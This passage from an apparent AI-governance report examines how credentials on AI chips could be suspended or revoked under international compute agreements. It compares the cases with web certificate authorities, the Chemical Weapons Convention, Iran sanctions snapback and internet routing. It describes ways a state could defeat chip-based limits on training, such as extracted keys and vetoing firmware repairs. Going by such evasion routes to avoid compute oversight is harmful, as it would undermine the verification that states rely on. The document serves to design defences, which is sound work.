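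That pressure would probably be greater with chips. A website's owner only has to install a new certificate, while the owner of a revoked GPU may have to replace the hardware. A cloud company about to lose 10,000 GPUs could make all of Alegeus's arguments and would have much more money at stake. Any deadline in an agreement would need the force of law in the vendor's home state, so that a judge could not treat the matter as a private contract dispute.

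### What makes web authorities meet their deadlines

The CA/Browser Forum gives a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a website's certificate if the authority has evidence that someone has obtained the private key. For less urgent problems, such as inaccurate information in the certificate, the authority should still act within 24 hours but may take up to five days. *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) introduced the five-day limit; previously, the 24-hour limit applied to all 15 listed problems.

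If someone steals the key of a subordinate authority, which can sign certificates for any number of websites, the deadline is seven days. The deadline is longer even though the theft is more dangerous, presumably because revoking a subordinate authority also invalidates every certificate it has signed. Negotiators of a chip agreement would face the same choice over a stolen provisioner key.

Even when an authority meets these deadlines, some users can remain exposed, because a status answer may be valid for up to ten days. A browser that stored a "good" answer just before a certificate was revoked could take that long to learn of the revocation, ten times as long as a 24-hour decision to revoke. The Forum is limiting this danger by making certificates expire sooner. According to SC Media UK's *Browser Certificates See Overhaul, 47 Day Lifespans by 2029* (2025), the maximum lifetime fell from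 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Nvidia's GPU certificates effectively never expire, so they lack this protection.

Yearly practice may also help. Since December 2025, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) has required authorities to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. But a plan does not guarantee speed. In October 2025, the Chinese authority SHECA reported a delayed revocation affecting 6,920 certificates, and said it was handling it under such a plan. Forum members are still arguing about the deadlines. Minutes from the CA/Browser Forum (2026) record a proposal to let authorities set longer deadlines for breaches of their own policies, provided those policies are stricter than the common rules.

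The main sanction is for browser makers to stop trusting an authority. In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, and it later set the start for 12 November. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Many of the failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). In *Entrust in Trouble*, Ristić (2024) traced the company's persistent problems to 2020. Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), expressed disappointment in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* and said the company was committed to improvement.

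Google's decision came only after years of problems, and it applied to new certificates, so it punished Entrust without immediately cutting off the websites that already used Entrust's certificates. During the DigiCert incident, according to Rowley's report, Google's Chrome team said that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that one late revocation did not by itself justify sanctions. The threat of sanctions therefore influences an authority's long-term behaviour but may not speed up the revocation that matters most.

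This threat would be harder to make against a chip vendor. Entrust's customers could buy certificates from dozens of competitors. If states stopped accepting Nvidia's new certificates, they would have no accepted proof of identity for many of the world's most advanced new chips, so Nvidia might reasonably expect the other parties to tolerate its delays.

### Extracted keys that vendors have not acted on

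In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors and private signing keys from AMD ones. Both companies responded that their products are not meant to resist the attack, because it requires physical access to the machine. Intel did not change its earlier position on such attacks (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). It also did not assign the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. AMD said it did not plan any mitigations (The Hacker News, 2025).

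According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said they also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on these processors. Nvidia does not appear to have published a comparable advisory, and there are no public reports that any of the three companies revoked certificates in response.

This may be a sensible commercial decision. A cloud company usually controls who enters its buildings, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. Revoking the certificates of every vulnerable processor would have hurt many customers who were in little danger. Under a compute agreement, however, the state suspected of cheating owns the building, so a vendor that excludes physical attacks from its security promises leaves out the attacks that most worry the other states.

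The web's rules are stricter. An authority must revoke a certificate within five days of learning of a proven method that exposes its private key, even if nobody has used the method on that key. If a chip agreement copied this rule unchanged, a published attack on one processor model could force the authority to revoke the credentials of every processor of that model. The parties would need to decide beforehand whether a demonstrated method is enough to require revocation, or whether they also need evidence that someone has used it on the chips in question.

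### When the suspect can veto the repair

The worst case for an agreement that the chips enforce is one in which the state exploiting a flaw must also approve the repair. Suppose again that state B has freed 100,000 of its million chips and can veto new firmware. The other states notice after ten days, and engineers need another week to write a repair. B then says it needs more time to study the code.

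From then on, the decision stage has no upper limit. B's free chips can complete a forbidden run every 29 days. If B also frees the other 900,000 during the delay, it can complete one in about three days, while the other states' chips still enforce the old limit.

Even if B gave in and signed the repair, it might be too late. Some chips might not install the repair until their current firmware expired, perhaps three months later. A late repair would mainly protect chips that B had not yet freed, because freed chips could run without valid firmware and might never install it.

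Under an agreement based on attestation alone, the other states could respond by immediately abandoning their own limits. This might start a dangerous race, because large amounts of unrestricted computing power would suddenly become available for forbidden work. But B would expect that reaction before cheating.

### How much delay an agreement can survive

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when a state would rather keep an agreement than break it. Two rival states both comply, and each can secretly defect. Once one discovers the other's defection, both race without limits. Neither gains by defecting first as long as

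*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against the value of continued cooperation, which counts as 1.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- *P(W|D)* is the probability that a state wins (*W*) if it is the first to defect (*D*).

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0, so the left side is the expected value of defecting, and the 1 on the right is the value of continuing to cooperate.

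Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for *U(W)* and 0.1 for *P(doom)*. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between a state that cares little about anything beyond its present position and one that values each additional piece of territory as much as the last. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cooperation holds as long as *P(W|D)* is below 1 / 1.35, or about 0.74.

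Delay matters because it gives the defector a longer head start. Aarne and Petrie expect *P(W|D)* to be close to 0.5 if the other side can respond quickly, and much higher if the defector can build a large lead first. They give no formula for the effect of delay, but a simple assumption shows how it could work. Suppose the two states start with equal chances, and every 90 days without a response halves the other state's chance of winning. After *t* days,

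*P(W|D)* = 1 − 0.5^(1 + *t*/90).

Applied to the four response times from the chip-day example, this gives:

| Days until the response takes effect | Chance that the first defector wins | Value of defecting | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 41 | 64% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 101 | 77% | 1.04 | No |
| 130 | 82% | 1.10 | No |

Under this assumption, the agreement can survive a delay of about 85 days. It can survive a 30-day negotiation if the revocation then spreads in a day, but a 90-day licence makes defection worthwhile even if the signers decide immediately. If the repair never happens, the defector's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the value of defecting approaches 1.35.

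The 85-day limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI progress is so fast that 30 days without a response halve the other state's chance, the limit falls to 28 days, which is shorter than the 30-day negotiation. If a state values winning at 2 instead of 1.5, the limit with the original 90-day halving time is only 15 days. A state that is already ahead also needs less of a head start to gain by defecting. If it would win an immediate race 65% of the time, the limit is about 39 days.

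A high enough risk of catastrophe would deter defection regardless of the delay. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at 1 / *U(W)*, but their own condition implies 1 − 1 / *U(W)*. If *U(W)* is 1.5, the risk would have to exceed one in three, not the two in three their formula gives.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. It treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe that destroys both states, though most states would rather lose. This makes defection look less attractive than it is. In the model, a high enough risk of catastrophe also deters even a state certain to win, but such a state could give up some of its lead to race more carefully. Aarne and Petrie think their basic conclusions would survive a more realistic version.

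For revocation, the most important simplification is that a state either cooperates or defects, and the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a defection. Real evidence would often be ambiguous. Ten thousand copied keys could be the first step of a national programme or the work of a few employees acting without their government's knowledge. Waiting is dangerous in the first case, but in the second, treating the copying as a defection and reacting within a day could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

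## Which procedures allow a fast response without enabling abuse?

A procedure can be both fast and hard to abuse if a few signers can suspend a credential briefly, but many must agree to revoke it permanently. Its weak point is the deadline for that final decision. If the credential automatically becomes valid again at the deadline, a violator can simply wait out the suspension, but if it stays suspended, a false accuser can keep it that way by stalling.

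### Suspension that lapses unless many signers confirm it

Suppose any two of seven signers can suspend a certificate for seven days, and five must sign to revoke it permanently. The thresholds and deadlines in the chip examples are illustrative. If the body can reach each signer 90% of the time, it can reach at least two of them more than 99.99% of the time and at least five 97.4% of the time. To block a suspension, six signers would have to refuse.

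This speed makes false alarms much more likely. If each signer independently has a 10% chance of joining a false accusation, the chance that at least two join is 15%, while the chance that at least five join is about 1 in 5,700. A body with this rule should therefore expect some wrongful suspensions and keep the harm from each one small.

Both sides could abuse the rule. A guilty state with two allies could refuse to confirm the suspension and wait for it to lapse. An accuser could suspend the same chips again as soon as it lapsed, and keep them suspended all year without ever persuading five signers. Barring a repeat for 90 days would limit suspension to 7 days in every 97. An exception for new evidence seems necessary, but the accusers shouldn't decide what counts as new. The rule could require a third signer for any repeat.

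Suspension suits certificates better than operating licences. If chips renewed 30-day licences on evenly spread dates, two signers could stop 23% of the chips by suspending renewals for a week. An agreement could instead let a suspension affect certificates immediately, while licences kept renewing until five signers confirmed it.

### One device, a batch or a root key

A wrongful suspension does more harm when it covers more chips. Under an agreement based on attestation, work on suspended chips counts as unexplained. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on the chips in the earlier examples, so suspending *N* chips leaves less than one run unexplained only if it lasts less than

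2.9 million / *N* days.

For 20,000 chips the limit is 145 days, but for a million chips it is less than three. The powers could be graded accordingly:

| What the signers suspend | Chips affected | Signers to start | Lapses after | Signers to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device certificate | 1 | 1 of 7 | 14 days | 4 of 7 |
| A production batch | 20,000 | 2 of 7 | 7 days | 5 of 7 |
| A root key | 1,000,000 | 3 of 7 | 2 days | 5 of 7 |

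A signer could evade the stricter procedure for batches by suspending 10,000 chips one at a time. The rules would need a cap, such as 100 chips per host state, above which the signer would have to use the batch procedure.

Batches would also be harder to misuse if each were spread across many countries. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer as random a collection of devices as possible, so that an attacker can't buy up a compromised batch. This would also mean that a state suspending a batch to hurt a rival would suspend some of its own chips. The protection disappears if the vendor makes a special model for one country, as Nvidia did with the H20 for China.

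Under grading, responding to the theft of a root key requires the most signatures, even though this theft is the most dangerous and leaves the least time to collect them. The parties could reduce this problem by having verifiers reject anything signed after the suspected date of the theft but still accept older certificates that a public log had already recorded. Google did something similar when Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates but continued to accept existing ones. Such a freeze on new certificates disrupts few working chips, so it might be safe to let two signers start one.

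### A stolen signing key, day by day

Suppose a thief copies the signing key of a provisioning facility that has certified 20,000 chips. The agreement requires a public log of device certificates, and verifiers reject any certificate missing from it, so the thief also has to log any fake certificates.

1. **Day 0.** Technicians in state C find 500 logged certificates for serial numbers that the factory never used. C and another signer freeze the key from 1 March, the date of the last entry that matches the factory's records.
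2. **Day 1.** Stored status answers have expired, so every verifier now rejects the 500 fakes. The vendor must give the body its issuing records.
3. **Day 3.** The body's engineers compare those records with the factory's production and report to all seven signers.
4. **Days 4 to 6.** The vendor certifies the 20,000 real chips again with a new signing key. Each chip proves its identity with its own device key, which the thief never had.
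5. **Day 7.** Five signers revoke the old key permanently.

If the thief had begun before 1 March, some fakes would keep working until the engineers found them on day 3. It would be more serious if state B had stolen the key, because B and two allies could refuse to sign on day 7, and the 500 fakes would become valid again.

For this narrow power, the opposite default seems better, with the freeze continuing until five signers lift it. An honest vendor would lose little, because it could keep certifying chips with another key. B would then need four other signers to unfreeze the stolen key.

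### A false accusation during a crisis

Suppose that states A and B are close to war. A and its ally D falsely claim that an agent has seen B's engineers copying device keys from a batch of 20,000 chips, all of them in B. A and D then suspend the batch for seven days.

The chips keep computing, and by the end of the week they have accumulated 140,000 unexplained chip-days, about 5% of a forbidden run. B can't prove that no one has copied the chips' keys, but it can offer a test. Inspectors choose a few hundred of the chips at random and switch them off for a day. If reports keep arriving under the identity of a chip that is off, someone else has its key. An absence of reports is weaker evidence that no one does, because a cheat could also have switched off any device using a copied key.

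On day 7 only three signers support A's claim, so the suspension lapses. The log keeps the names of the states that started it and the evidence they submitted.

B has escaped serious harm only if A couldn't do anything drastic during the week. For example, A might have announced that B was cheating and begun its own unrestricted training. The agreement should therefore state that a suspension alone does not release any country from its limits. Even so, a government that expects war within days may not care how the vote turns out.

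### Inspections that go ahead unless most members object

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council stops it. The Council can do so only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision, and the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

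The Council has 41 members, and 31 must object to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, all 31 objections must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not object. Not voting therefore helps the accuser, whereas it would help the accused if an inspection required votes in favour.

A seven-member chip body couldn't copy this rule word for word. Stopping an inspection would take six votes (three quarters of seven, rounded up), but only five members could vote, so the body could never stop one.

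The convention deals with abuse mostly after the inspection. The Council reviews the final report, considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and if so examines whether it should bear some of the cost. During the inspection, the host may shield sensitive equipment and confidential information unrelated to the convention. The convention's verification annex also gives the host up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to grant access to the site, and a laboratory could move many chips in that time.

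No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have feared a retaliatory request. Either way, there is little evidence of how the procedure would work between rivals in a crisis.

The default is tolerable because an unjustified inspection inconveniences the host and reduces its secrecy somewhat, but leaves its factories running. A similar rule might work for inspecting a data centre, and perhaps for suspending certificates, but probably not for withholding operating licences.

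### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes otherwise

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made the return of UN sanctions the default after a formal complaint. In July 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which prepared the way for lifting the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). If a participant in the deal later notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned.

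Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran. Under this "snapback" procedure, sanctions would return unless a resolution kept them lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution.

France, Germany and Britain started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of Resolution 2231 and lost by the same count. Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive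 Plan of Action*). The three European governments and the United States held that the sanctions returned that weekend.

Russia had argued in *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025) that the Europeans first had to take their complaint through the deal's own dispute procedure, which began with a joint commission and could continue to ministers or a three-member advisory board. It also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. China blamed Iran's reduced compliance on the US withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

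States also disagreed about who counted as a "participant". In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States claimed that it could still start snapback after leaving the deal because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Most Council members rejected the claim.

The sanctions formally returned, but the dispute then shifted to their implementation. In June 2026, according to the research organisation Security Council Report (2026), China, Russia and Iran considered the matter closed since October 2025, while the Europeans and their supporters considered the sanctions and the committee overseeing them restored. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the dispute had contributed to the Council's longest ever delay in choosing committee leaders. In September, the Iran committee still had no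 chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later, Russia and China vetoed a US draft to extend monitoring of the sanctions, despite 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*).

A reversed default can thus overcome a veto on the decision, but not a veto on the staff and money needed to carry it out. A chip agreement would have some advantage here, because verifiers could apply a signed suspension automatically. But a state that denied the suspension was lawful could set its own verifiers to ignore it. The conditions for starting a suspension should therefore be ones that a verifier can check, such as two valid signatures and a notice logged at least 24 hours earlier, rather than whether the accusers have consulted in good faith,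 which software cannot check.

Snapback also shows why a reversed default needs a way to lift the measures it triggers. Polyanskiy complained that Resolution 2231 contained no way to lift the restored sanctions. The US replied that diplomacy could still remove them, but that would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. On the same terms, one hostile state could make a chip suspension permanent.

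### How an authority could take down a network's addresses

Computer scientists have studied abusive revocation most closely in internet routing. Networks tell one another which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and a network that announces somebody else's block may receive that owner's traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) counters this by having five regional registries certify who holds each block. Holders can certify parts of their blocks to customers, and they sign authorisations that name the network allowed to announce each part. *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption* (Testart and Wolff, 2025) reports that about half of all routed blocks were in the system by August 2025.

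*On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines how an authority in this hierarchy could turn against a network below it. The authority could openly revoke a certificate, but it could also act less visibly. In one example, the American provider Sprint wants to invalidate one authorisation issued by a smaller company, Continental Broadband. Revoking the company's certificate would also invalidate four other authorisations, and the outcry might deter Sprint. Sprint could instead replace the certificate with a nearly identical one that leaves out 256 addresses covered only by the targeted authorisation. The other four would stay valid, and no revocation list would show the change.

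The victim might have little legal recourse because the hierarchy crosses borders. The North American registry could invalidate authorisations for networks in Europe and the Middle East, which have no say in how it is run. Cooper and colleagues compare the authority to a landlord who can evict a tenant over a business or political disagreement and isn't bound by the laws that normally restrict evictions.

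As with chips, the harm depends on how verifiers respond. A network that drops invalid routes may be unable to reach the victim, while one that only prefers valid routes may still get through. About 25% of networks enforced the checks in 2024, according to *RPKI* (2024). A chip vendor wouldn't need Sprint's method, since each device certificate covers a single chip. But it could also act quietly in other ways, such as letting the reference values for one firmware version lapse, and a rule that made only revocations public wouldn't reveal this.

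### Asking the affected party to consent

*From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) proposed that an authority obtain signed consent before revoking a certificate, from its holder and from everyone below the holder who would lose IP addresses. The authority would publish these consents. It could still revoke the certificate if any were missing, because it might have to act after a key theft or after losing contact with the holder, but verifiers would then raise an alarm naming the authority and the victim.

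Each authority would also publish a signed inventory of its certificates that includes a fingerprint of the previous inventory. Verifiers could compare fingerprints to check that the authority wasn't showing different records to different people. A verifier could sometimes prove the authority's misconduct to others, but if records were missing, the verifier could not tell an attack from a failed connection. In December 2013, inventories at the Latin American internet registry expired, apparently by mistake, and made 4,217 pairings of address blocks and networks unusable.

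Obtaining consent looked manageable. Heilman and colleagues found that revoking a certificate would require consent from 1.6 networks on average. A few certificates affected more than a hundred networks, and the researchers considered it desirable that these would be hard to revoke.

Consent works well when the chip owner is the victim of a theft, because the owner wants the stolen key cancelled and can agree within hours, without a vote by the signers. A suspect will refuse consent. Unless the agreement gives the suspect a veto, that refusal can at most send the case to the signers and make the dispute public.

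The routing proposal mostly avoids the problem of stolen keys because its security proofs assume that nobody steals them. With chips, anyone who has copied a device key can sign a consent with it. One party to the agreement could extract the key from another party's chip, sign a consent to the chip's revocation, and make an attack look voluntary. Consent should therefore come from a separate key that the owner keeps outside the chip.

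*Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities* (Shrishak and Shulman, 2020) instead proposes that several registries sign any change together. This prevents one registry from acting alone, whereas the consent rule only exposes a registry that does. But joint signing also lets registries block a justified change, which an alarm does not.

### Logs, appeals and replacement credentials

A public log discourages wrongful revocation, because the signers cannot hide what they did, and exposes certificates that nobody should have issued. In *request for feedback*, the network engineer Snijders (2021) suggested a public transparency project for RPKI certificates, which are used in internet routing. A chip log would have to conceal some details, since a full list of serial numbers and owners could reveal the size of a military data centre. The log could use scrambled identifiers that only the owner and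 the inspectors could match to real chips.

An appeal shortens wrongful revocations, but it can prolong a security compromise if the credential becomes valid again while the appeal is pending. The court order that delayed DigiCert's revocations had this effect. An appeal panel could instead have ten days to decide whether to reinstate a credential, which would stay suspended until the panel ruled. The panel would need to see secret evidence, and a state that refused to show it any should lose the case.

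Compensation mainly reduces the owner's loss from a wrongful suspension. If 20,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each stand idle for a week, the owner loses about $6.7 million. Making accusers pay whenever they are wrong would discourage false accusations, but also honest ones based on incomplete evidence, so more compromises would go unreported. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, charging the accuser is considered only in cases of abuse. A common fund could pay for honest mistakes. Neither arrangement would restrain a great power in a crisis, because $6.7 million is trivial to it.

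Replacing revoked certificates quickly may help most, because the signers then need less evidence to revoke. Under the earlier rule, revoking makes sense once the probability of compromise exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm from a wrongful revocation and *M* is the harm from a missed compromise. If each does 9 units of harm, the threshold is 50%. If a new certificate arrives in two days instead of two months and *W* falls to 1, the threshold falls to 10%. The signers can then act earlier on real compromises, and wrongful revocations do less harm.

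Quick replacement also makes a refusal to consent stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose 10% of suspected owners are guilty, and 95% of those refuse. If replacement is slow and half of the innocent owners also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to only 17%. If replacement is quick and only 5% of innocent owners refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 68%.

Replacing credentials is easy only when the chip's own secret is safe. If someone steals a provisioner's key, the vendor can certify the same device keys again. If someone extracts a device key from the chip's fuses, the owner needs a new chip unless the old one has a second built-in secret. The vendor's home state would also have to authorise replacements in advance, when it joined the agreement, so that its export controls could not block them.
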